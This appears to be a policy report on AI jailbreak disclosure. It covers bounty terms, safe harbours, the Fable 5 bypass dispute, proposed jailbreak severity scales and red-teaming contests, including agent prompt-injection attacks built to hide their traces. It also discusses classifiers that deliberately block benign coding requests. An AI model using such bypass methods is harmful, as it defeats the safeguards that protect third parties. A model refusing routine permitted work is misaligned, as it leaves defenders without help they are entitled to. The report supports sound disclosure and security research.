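| Google's in-product tools | Complaints about individual answers | None | No special terms | No special terms |
| Meta | None | None | No special terms | No special terms |
| SpaceXAI's email address | Any | None promised | No special terms | No special terms |

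Finders can often publish more freely when a company offers them less. Barton-Cooper could write about his report to xAI, but he would have needed permission to write about a similar report to OpenAI's or Anthropic's weapons bounty.

### Confidentiality agreements

Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may tell people that the programme exists and that they are in it. They need permission to disclose almost anything else, including jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed. Unlike an ordinary embargo, this restriction lasts until Anthropic chooses to lift it, and Anthropic has little reason to do so if the finding is embarrassing.

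Barton-Cooper and Gleave see this as a retreat from norms that security researchers fought hard to establish. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty. She asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they may not be paid for the work.

There is a good case for confidentiality when a jailbreak could help someone build a weapon, because the harmful answers stay dangerous after the fix. Anthropic's list of test questions is also sensitive, because it shows what the company's experts consider most useful to an attacker and because future participants will face the same questions. Even a blocked prompt can be worth keeping secret if a small variation still works, or if the original works on another company's model. A 60-day confidentiality promise wouldn't address any of these risks. Barton-Cooper and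 Gleave accept the case for keeping full prompts and harmful outputs confidential.

But the agreements cover far more than that. Suppose a participant in a similar programme at Quince's developer wanted to publish this:

> In May I found a universal jailbreak that got Quince 4 to answer most of the company's biology test questions. The company fixed it in 23 days and paid me $20,000.

An attacker could learn almost nothing from this statement, but a hospital or government department choosing between models could learn that Quince's safeguards had failed and that the company had repaired them fairly quickly. With enough statements like this, outsiders could compare how fast different developers repair their safeguards. Under Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms, the participant would need permission to publish the statement.

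If finders need a company's permission to publish, customers will see only the findings that the company is happy to share, even if it often gives permission. A better agreement would list a few facts that the finder may publish after a fixed period, such as the model's name, the type of harm and how long the repair took.

The agreements also don't make clear whether a participant may warn a second company about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. Until they do, a finder who already knows that several models are vulnerable should tell the other companies before signing.

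Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that Anthropic's cyber channel is more open because the suspension of Fable 5 put pressure on the company, not because cyber jailbreaks are less severe. Pressure probably helped, but there is also a reasonable argument for treating cyber and biological jailbreaks differently. Software companies can patch a bug that a jailbroken model finds, whereas nobody can immunise people against a new pathogen in a few weeks. This justifies more secrecy about biological prompts and answers, but not about how long a repair took.

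Strict terms can also reduce security by deterring the people a company most needs. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Honest finders may not take part at all. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, most comments on the technology forum Hacker News were critical, and one commenter with an interest in the field thought the agreement was a lot to ask. These comments don't show how many skilled testers decided not to apply, and companies probably don't know either.

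### Legal risk and safe harbour

A researcher who tests a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's usage policy. The company could close her account or sue her, and she may not be able to afford a lawyer even for a case she would win. A safe harbour is meant to remove these worries.

Piao and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the policies that mention AI contain some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that don't. But a safe harbour normally protects only research that follows the policy, and most policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them.

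Anthropic, for example, promises in its infrastructure bounty policy not to take legal action over good-faith research that complies with the policy, and it alone decides whether the research complied. The policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, so someone who emails one to the address in the policy can't be sure the promise covers them. The promise doesn't mention account closures, and it can't bind a prosecutor or another company.

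The rules on publication have a similar gap. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to disclose vulnerabilities and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it also asks them to tell no one until it gives written confirmation, for which it sets no deadline. Finders may report similar vulnerabilities in other organisations' services, so the rules seem to let a finder tell Google about a weakness in Gemini as long as she doesn't mention that Claude has it too.

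In 2024, Longpre and other researchers proposed a broader arrangement in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They asked AI companies for a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect their accounts from suspension. For many testers, losing the account is the more immediate concern. Someone who sends a model 40 requests for harmful chemical advice looks like an attacker to an automated monitor, and a ban could quickly end her project.

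An attacker can claim to be a researcher, so a company can't exempt everyone who makes that claim from its rules. It needs some way to check testers before they begin. Anthropic's biology bounty partly solves this by giving the people it accepts separate access for authorised red teaming. In return, they sign a confidentiality agreement.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) covered flaws in general-purpose AI more widely. It called for legal protection, standard reports and a way to pass those reports along the supply chain. Such a route is needed because the garden shop may have built its chatbot on another company's model. If a researcher reports a jailbreak to the shop, nobody there can retrain the model, and they may not know whom to tell. FLARE-AI has since provided a standard form, but the form doesn't give researchers legal protection.

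Companies may need outside testers more for AI than for ordinary software. HackerOne, the bounty platform that hosts Anthropic's programmes, told the British government in its *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026) that conventional automated scanning doesn't reliably detect jailbreaks or prompt injection. HackerOne makes money from human testers, so it has an interest in saying this. If it is right, though, companies will find it harder to replace testers who stay away for fear of a lawsuit.

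American states have so far done little to help researchers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten measures in seven states, four of which had become law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. All ten regulate large AI developers. They create no new offences for researchers, but they also lack a safe harbour for people who use an advanced model in authorised security work, such as testing a client's network.

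Disclose.io expects the effect on research to be indirect. For example, a Michigan bill would make developers plan for any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", without distinguishing criminals from authorised testers. The bill covers only disasters that cause more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no authorised test would cause harm close to that scale. A cautious developer might still block any request that resembles an attack.

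Disclose.io says this is an inference and that AI companies were already refusing such requests. Anthropic expects Fable 5's classifiers to block some uses, including red teaming and bug bounties, until it can better limit access to people it trusts. The bills would give companies another reason to keep such restrictions.

Connecticut's law is the most careful of the ten. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, or beyond what the owner has authorised, that damages data or a system. A test with the owner's permission is therefore not a cyberattack, and a developer doesn't have to treat it as one when planning for risks, though it can still block the test. The definition may also do little for someone testing the AI model itself, because her authorisation depends on the developer's own rules.

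### The repair work behind a bounty

In September 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post with advice on programmes for reporting ways past AI safeguards. The advice draws partly on the institute's experience of judging a public red-teaming competition and testing advanced models.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies broadly welcomed the new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic. They recommended that a programme define its scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success, and that the developer review its own system and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. They also recommended making reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance by giving each one a unique identifier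 and providing tools to copy and share them.

Anthropic's biology bounty has a clear scope, since participants receive the questions they have to get the model to answer, but its internal rubric makes it harder for them to know how good the answers must be. Finders who use Google's thumbs-down button get no acknowledgement and can't track what happens to their complaints.

Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the two bodies also warned developers to have mature processes for managing security and handling disclosures first, or they may mishandle incoming reports. The bodies expected sorting and managing reports to take significant effort, and said that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

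A generous bounty can bring in jailbreaks faster than a company can fix them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company offers $35,000 for a universal jailbreak and receives 400 reports a month. If each report takes two hours to check, the company needs five full-time engineers to check them all. Perhaps 20 of the reports are genuine and describe different jailbreaks, but the team that retrains the classifiers can fix only eight a month. After a year, 144 working jailbreaks remain unfixed. The people who found them know how to use them, and if they have signed a confidentiality agreement like Anthropic's, they can't warn anyone.

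The company would have learned a lot about its weaknesses, but learning about the 144 it hadn't fixed would not have made its users safer. It could hire more people to retrain the classifiers, or look for changes that block many jailbreaks at once. Until then, it might do better to stop advertising the bounty and keep a simple, unpaid channel open for anyone who finds a jailbreak anyway.

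## How can the severity of a jailbreak be judged?

A company with 144 unfixed jailbreaks and enough engineers to fix eight a month needs a measure of severity to decide which to fix first. A government that hears about a jailbreak also needs one to decide whether to step in. The AI industry had no agreed measure in June 2026, when Anthropic, the US government and outside security experts disagreed about how much a single bypass of Claude Fable 5 mattered. Two proposed scales followed within five months.

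### The Fable 5 dispute

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, used the same underlying model. Mythos had fewer safeguards against hacking and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. In the worst case, a jailbreak of Fable could give anyone the abilities of Mythos.

Shortly after Amazon's researchers jailbroke Fable, the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met White House officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The officials decided to restrict the models, and President Trump approved. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that concerns about Chinese access to Mythos had also alarmed the administration, so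 the jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the decision.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received the export controls that led it to suspend both models. The controls applied even to its own foreign employees. Mowshowitz reproduces Anthropic's statement from that day in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*. The company said the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. It also said it had seen a demonstration of the technique that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass.

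Some American organisations got Mythos back on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with the new classifier.

### How much did Amazon's bypass add?

Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same is based on its own tests. Several models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce Fable's one demonstration of an exploit.

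Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result, and it gives neither the number of attempts nor the number of false alarms in the comparison. "Could identify" might therefore mean on the first attempt or on the fiftieth. False alarms matter because a model that lists one real bug among 40 imaginary ones is much less useful to an attacker than a model that lists only the real one.

The choice of vulnerabilities also affects what a test can show about severity. A responsible tester has good reason to demonstrate a jailbreak on old, minor bugs, but those are the bugs weaker models are most likely to succeed on, and their training data may include descriptions of them. A test on known bugs therefore can't settle the more important question of whether the same bypass would have let Fable find new vulnerabilities that other models miss.

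Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the controls, organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook. In Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Stamos said there was no evidence that Amazon had got Fable to do anything that Opus, GPT-5.5 and Chinese models couldn't, though he didn't fault Amazon for doing the research. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he also said that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous chain of attacks, that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon wasn't claiming otherwise.

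Katie Moussouris's opinion carries more weight than most because she had read Amazon's report. She found the bypass easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it (Kahn, 2026, in Fortune). She told the Washington Examiner that Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to produce output that could, in several stages, lead to proof-of-concept code. She is less dismissive than Stamos, since she concedes that the safeguards failed to stop something they were meant to stop.

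The administration's side is harder to assess because officials talked mostly about Anthropic's behaviour. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* relays complaints they made to Axios, including that Anthropic had released Fable without waiting for the clearinghouse in Trump's June executive order and that it had known a jailbreak could happen. Anthropic had said at the launch that jailbreaks were possible. None of the complaints includes technical evidence that Fable had done something other models couldn't. Senator Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether national security was the real motive, given the administration's hostility toward the company.

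The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, was the closest to a neutral assessor. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion of the safeguards as a whole, and it doesn't confirm the comparison with weaker models. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), an article in a security newsletter, says CAISI independently verified that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't include that claim.

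Amazon was satisfied with the outcome. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Amazon vice president Herzog wrote that the company's red team had helped improve Fable's protections and that the result didn't give adversaries significant new capabilities. Her statement is about the repaired model, so it is compatible with either view of the original.

The public evidence suggests that the bypass was probably minor. But in June, anyone who wanted to show that had to argue from scratch about which comparisons were relevant.

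### Bypassing a safeguard that blocks too much

Part of the disagreement came from how Fable's safeguards work. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable's classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk ones, such as developing exploits, which professionals also do in authorised tests. They are meant to allow benign work such as debugging. Low-risk uses fall in between, and include searching for vulnerabilities that other models can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests but deliberately block a large share.

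Anthropic sets its classifier to block many requests that are probably harmless, because one that blocked only clearly dangerous requests would miss some dangerous ones. It calls this buffer a safety margin, and for Fable it made the margin larger than ever before. Someone can therefore get past the safeguard without obtaining anything dangerous. Anthropic considers Amazon's technique a minor jailbreak of this kind. It distinguishes these from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable, although Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, has claimed to have broken the model.

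A wide safety margin produces more jailbreak reports for the same amount of danger. If a developer doubles the number of harmless requests it blocks, testers will find more jailbreaks that yield only harmless answers, and a simple count of jailbreaks will make that developer look worse than a less cautious one.

The margin also harms defenders. After the dispute, Anthropic's new classifier blocked routine coding requests more often, to stop a technique that the company considered minor. Moussouris objects to "trigger-happy guardrails" because software bugs remain in place when a model refuses to look for them. Overstating a jailbreak's severity can therefore do harm even after the model is back online.

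### Anthropic's draft scale

In early July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it had worked with its Glasswing partners. The five levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader gives points on four axes:

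| Axis | Few points | Many points |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts' work |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
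| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain is scored from 0 to 4. If it is 0, the grader stops and rates the finding CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is. For breadth and discoverability, the cases in the "few points" column score 0.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization can be hard to tell apart because both involve expertise. Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak that only a highly skilled prompter can use, but that does the work of a highly skilled hacker, scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

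The grader adds up the points, and the total determines the provisional level. The grader may raise this level if the total seems to understate the danger, but may not lower it. Anthropic suggests three reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has produced something very dangerous on its own, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software; the jailbreak can't be fixed soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed ones.

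Adding up points for such different things is easier to justify if the points work like a logarithmic scale, where adding points means multiplying the danger. If each point stands for a threefold increase, a jailbreak with two points for gain and two for breadth is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times as dangerous as one with none. But zero points for gain would leave the total danger unchanged, so a useless trick that everybody knows could still collect enough points for ease and discoverability to look serious. Stopping the scoring at zero gain prevents this.

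The rule also means that a tiny disagreement about capability gain could move a finding up by more than one level. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's technique has no capability gain and belongs at CJS-0. But if another grader decided that Fable found the same bugs with slightly fewer false alarms, the technique would get one point for capability gain, and all the other axes would count. The bypass was easy, according to Moussouris, and Fortune had published it by 15 June, so it would get full points for discoverability.

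*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of its severity scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless, tutorial-style demonstration of SQL injection (a well-known way to attack databases) is rated CJS-0. These two are easy to rank even without a scale, so the real test will be whether two graders agree about cases like Amazon's.

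### Log4Shell, then and now

Anthropic's most useful example is about timing. Log4Shell was a vulnerability in Log4j, which many Java programs use to keep logs. When it became public in December 2021, it scored 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity scale for software vulnerabilities (Beraud, 2024).

Anthropic gives three versions of a hypothetical example in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a vulnerability with a CVSS score of 10. The model does the same thing in each version, but the capability gain depends on what other tools could find at the time. In two versions, the jailbreak happens in December 2021, when no other tool or model could have found the vulnerability, so the gain is large. In the third, it happens today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell. The gain is zero, so the grader stops there and rates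 the jailbreak CJS-0.

The early versions also show why Anthropic lets graders raise a level. A jailbreak that could reveal only Log4Shell would get no points for breadth, even though that vulnerability affected software worldwide. The exception for a new critical vulnerability in widely deployed software covers this case.

A fourth version, which Anthropic doesn't discuss, is set a few days after the disclosure on 9 December 2021. ITPro's *Log4Shell* reports that the security firm Check Point counted 40,000 attempted attacks in the first 12 hours and 830,000 after three days. By then anyone could read about the vulnerability, so a model that found it would have added very little. The jailbreak's score would have been near zero even though attacks were widespread. That is reasonable, because the score measures the danger the jailbreak adds. Hospital technicians deciding whether to patch their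 servers that week needed to know how severe the vulnerability itself was.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the information-sharing agreement mentioned earlier, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, says its purpose is a common way to measure attempts to get past models' cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* gives the details. There are again four ratings, each from 0 to 3:

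| Rating | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing tools and models | The model attacks about as well as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target, and nobody can adapt it | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
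| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two ratings make up the severity score, and the last two make up the likelihood score. The Forum adds the two scores to get a final rating from low to critical. It is accepting comments on the system until 21 December and advises against relying on it in the meantime.

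The framework clearly resembles Anthropic's draft. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic was a founding member of the Forum but says it has no confirmation that the company helped write the framework. The two documents still differ in some important ways.

Anthropic's draft and the Forum define the top of the scale for capability gain differently. Anthropic's draft requires output that would impress an expert or greatly speed up their work, while the Forum compares the jailbroken model with a model that has no safeguards. For Fable 5, the natural comparison is Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. If Stamos is right that only the Mythos models could carry out autonomous chains of attacks, Amazon's technique was far below a 3.

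The Forum also gives capability gain more control over the result. In Anthropic's draft it can stop the scoring at zero, but above zero it is one number among four. In the Forum's framework it acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other ratings. Two invented jailbreaks show why this could be important:

| | Gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known trick that slightly improves a simple attack | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
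| A secret method that removes nearly all of a model's cyber safeguards | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

Simple addition ranks them equally, but most engineers would want to fix the second before the first. A ceiling should keep the first from being rated too high, and a floor should keep the second from being rated too low. Under Anthropic's draft, a grader would have to notice the problem and raise the second's rating by hand.

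The Forum also defines zero more carefully. A jailbreak that helps someone overwhelm a website with traffic might provide no capability gain, because criminals already sell this as a service. The Forum says developers should still deal with such a jailbreak through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings. A busy team could more easily close a report that carries Anthropic's label, "informational".

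### A baseline that moves

Both scales measure a jailbreak against whatever else is available at the time, so its score falls as other models improve. This makes sense for a single developer deciding what to fix first, because blocking a jailbreak protects hardly anyone if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere in five minutes.

Rating a jailbreak as less severe because attackers could use another model can go wrong for the industry as a whole. Suppose only jailbroken versions of Quince 4 and Medlar 2 can find a certain type of bug. Quince's developer rates its jailbreak's severity at zero because attackers could use Medlar, and Medlar's developer does the same because attackers could use Quince. Both reports get low priority, though the world would be safer if both companies fixed their models.

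A partial solution is to count only what a rival model will do without a jailbreak. Anthropic's statement of 12 June met this standard by saying that other models had found the vulnerabilities without a bypass. But the standard fails if jailbreaking a rival costs almost nothing. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, puts the cost of developing an attack on Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24, which would hardly deter a criminal. A better baseline would include what such models can do once jailbroken. Their skill may be well below Fable's, so a jailbreak of Fable could still be harmful even when a rival is cheap to jailbreak.

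Graders may also disagree about what rival models can do. In *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, mtslive describes a Wall Street Journal headline that China had matched Anthropic in cybersecurity. Mowshowitz flatly denied this. According to mtslive, the newspaper had relied partly on one narrow test. A grader who believed the headline would give many Fable jailbreaks no points for capability gain, while one who believed Mowshowitz might give them several.

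The baseline can also fall, in principle. If the developers of the weakest hosted models fix them, attackers lose an alternative, and a jailbreak of a stronger model becomes more useful to them. In practice, open-weight models limit how far the baseline can fall, because copies stay in circulation. A score is valid only for the day it was calculated, so it should include the date and a list of the models used for comparison. A developer with hundreds of old reports would also have to rescore them occasionally, because neither proposal's four ratings update automatically.

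### When publication raises the score

Publishing a jailbreak makes it easier to discover, which raises its score even though the model hasn't changed. On the Forum's scale, a method that was very expensive to find could go from 0 to 3 for ease of discovery once it is published. If each point again stands for a threefold increase in danger, those three points make the method 27 times as dangerous.

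The higher score is correct for a team deciding how quickly to respond. A trick that anyone could work out already scores near the maximum for discoverability, so publishing it barely changes the total.

The score causes problems when people use it for other purposes. If a company bases its bounties on CJS levels, a researcher who posts a jailbreak on a forum might earn more than one who reports it privately, because the public post gets full points for discoverability and the private report gets none. A company that wants to prevent publication could also truthfully tell a finder that her article would raise the finding's severity from medium to high, even if the article left out every detail an attacker could use.

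Using two separate numbers would avoid most of this. The Forum already groups its ratings into severity and likelihood. Bounties and comparisons between models should use the severity number, because publication doesn't directly affect it. For decisions about disclosure, the developer and the finder could estimate the likelihood number twice, once assuming the exploit stays secret and once assuming the article is published as drafted, and then discuss the difference. An article that names only a broad class of technique might raise the number by one point, while one that includes the full exploit might raise it by three.

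### Who does the grading?

Capability gain is the most important number in both proposals. Developers usually work it out themselves because they have the jailbreak, the logs and the staff, but they also have a commercial reason to find that the gain was small, as Anthropic did in June.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it evaluates will lack credibility, just as a vulnerability scale run by software vendors would. It would prefer the scale to be owned by a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The newsletter's author discloses that he helped found that project, whose founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Moving the scale to OWASP would therefore bring in more outsiders, but AI developers would still be involved.

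Letting anyone check a severity score may matter more than who owns the scale. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic could have published the number of attempts each model needed, the number of false alarms and the grading rules, and let CAISI publish its own conclusions. None of this would have helped an attacker much, since the vulnerabilities were already known. A finder who disagrees with a developer's score could then say which number she thinks is wrong.

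Governments and finders can be biased too. A finder may want a large bounty or a frightening headline, and Warner suspected that the administration was hostile to Anthropic. An outside grader would need access to the exploit and to several companies' models, as well as some protection from companies, governments and finders.

### What the scores leave out

For nearly two decades, software security teams have used CVSS to score the severity of vulnerabilities, and the newsletter Resilient Cyber draws mostly discouraging lessons from it. A CVSS score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a vulnerability or whether the affected machine is reachable from the internet. According to the newsletter, one study found that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random, and CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores. A separate system now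 estimates the chance that attackers will use a given vulnerability within 30 days.

Developers of hosted models could judge severity better by looking for actual misuse. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. If it searched those records for a newly reported technique and found 50 accounts using it, that would be stronger evidence of urgency than any estimate of how easy the technique is to discover. Neither scale rates observed misuse separately, and only the developer would have the evidence.

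The scales also barely account for where a model is deployed. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer service chatbot with a model that can act on a company's live systems. If a jailbreak gets the garden shop's chatbot to explain a common hacking tool, the shop is embarrassed by a screenshot. The same jailbreak in an assistant that manages the shop's payments could empty its bank account. Both proposals are designed to rate cases where an attacker uses a model against someone else, so a company that builds on a model has to judge the danger to itself separately.

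Neither scale gives points for the number of companies affected. A jailbreak that works on five developers' models scores the same for breadth as one that works on a single model, if both unlock the same kinds of attack. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for generative AI, does count the companies. Its score out of 10 gives 25% of the weight to the share of vendors affected, 15% to the share of models, 30% to how many subjects the technique works for, and 30% to how completely the model supplies the forbidden content. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works for two of three subjects, and gets answers that are 80% complete scores 6.95.

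That score would help a coordinator decide how many companies to contact. But it doesn't account for capability gain, so a jailbreak that extracts a perfect copy of a textbook chapter from every model could get the maximum score.

*JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) explains that 0DIN's system covers chemical and biological threats. The other two systems cover only hacking, and adapting them to biology would take more than new examples, because a grader can test a software exploit on a spare computer but nobody can responsibly test whether a model's advice would produce a more dangerous virus. Graders would have to judge capability gain from the opinions of a few specialists, who may disagree and can't publish their reasons in full.

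Ease of weaponization would also need a new definition. In Anthropic's draft, it measures the effort needed to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. The model can do much of that work in hacking, but in biology most of it happens in a laboratory after the conversation ends. A jailbreak that works on the first try could get full points for prompting even if its user is still years from having a weapon.

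Stopping the assessment at zero gain is also riskier in biology, because nobody can patch people the way they patch software. An assessor could wrongly give a biological jailbreak a zero because each fact in the answer is in some library, even though a novice could not have chosen the right facts and put them in order. A biology scale would therefore need to give points for selecting and explaining known information, and a second specialist would need to review doubtful zeros before anyone closes the report.

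## How can red teaming avoid becoming a contest for prestige?

The motives that can distort a severity score also affect the testing, because testers choose which weaknesses to look for and developers choose which tests to announce.

### What each side gains

Suppose two researchers start testing Quince 4 on the day of its release. The first gets it to write something outrageous within an hour, posts a screenshot and gives the trick a catchy name. The second spends six weeks measuring how often the safeguards fail across 40 kinds of request, then sends the developer a table of results. Engineers would probably learn more from the table, but the first researcher will get more followers and perhaps a job from the screenshot.

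Testers who compete for prestige have good reason to pick an easy model and an easy kind of request. They also have reason to publish early, because a rival could post the same trick during an embargo. When many testers look for the same easy success, the developer receives many duplicate reports. Once a tester has been credited, helping to check the repair brings her no further recognition, while a new jailbreak might.

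A developer would like to announce at launch that experts attacked its model for thousands of hours and failed. It can make that result more likely without lying, by defining a successful attack narrowly or by testing stricter safeguards than its customers will get.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined the research literature and six red-teaming exercises, most of them run by AI companies. They concluded that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They accept that companies may do valuable testing in private, but they find the public descriptions too vague to judge. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and no standard existed for what to report.

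They also found evidence that some testers prefer easy targets. In one exercise, some testers with limited time kept returning to the same type of harm because the model produced it so readily, which may leave harms that are harder to elicit untested. These testers were crowdworkers with little fame at stake, so limited time can be enough to cause the problem.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object to exercises that aim to collect as many clever "gotcha" flags as possible (a flag is the token a player captures in a hacking game to prove a success). They want organisations to track each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix hasn't caused a new one. Without those steps, they say, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise". They argue this from experience in cybersecurity and don't measure how many findings go unfixed.

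### A contest for written reports

The clearest evidence that rewards change testers' behaviour comes from the second Generative Red Team, held in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Cattell had planned to try out parts of Coordinated Flaw Disclosure there. The organisers paid for written reports that demonstrated a flaw, not for each successful attack (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, *To Err is AI*, 2024).

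The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a filter called WildGuard. OLMo's model card made deliberately unachievable claims, and the organisers challenged participants to disprove them. A panel judged whether each reported flaw mattered, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the card. Over two days, 495 people produced 200 reports, and the panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

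The panel had to change the rules on the first day. Many participants sent a single prompt that had produced a harmful answer, which doesn't establish a systematic flaw because even a well-defended model fails occasionally. The panel sent most reports back. To keep people interested, it added a $50 prize for an interesting single prompt, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Jailbreaks were easy to mass-produce, so participants sent in large numbers of them to collect $50 for each. By the end of the day, the panel had stopped paying the small prize for jailbreaks.

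One security engineer's experience suggests that both changes helped. He was annoyed when the panel rejected his single prompts, encouraged when it began paying $50 for them, and annoyed again when it stopped. He then did the systematic work and left with $2,350, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the small prizes, but they are interpreting one person's behaviour, and there was no comparison group offered different prizes.

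Another participant, a policy researcher, showed without using a jailbreak that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, and that the card appeared to permit this. The organisers changed the card to rule out legal advice. This was easy to do but left the model unchanged, so anyone who hadn't read the card could still get the same advice. The reports also led the panel to discover that it had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than it had intended, a mistake that an engineer can correct.

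The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't submit a model's failures without its refusals. When the panel checked several reports, it found that the records didn't match what the participants had claimed.

### Contests for successful attacks

Most large contests reward people for breaking the model. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, held one for AI agents, which are models that can use tools to do things like send email or buy goods. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, reports the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up in which an attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final answer. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*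 (2025) describes a third contest, a week-long public challenge from February 2025.

| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifier challenge | 339 | Over 300,000 chat interactions | Four people passed all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak | $55,000 |
| Gray Swan's agent challenge | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 breaches of policy | $171,800 |
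| Gray Swan's follow-up | 464 | About 272,000 | 8,648 | $40,000 |

The prizes in Gray Swan's agent challenge averaged less than $3 per successful attack, while Anthropic paid successful entrants an average of $13,750 each. Gray Swan's arrangement encourages people to produce many successes, while Anthropic's encourages them to keep working on one difficult problem.

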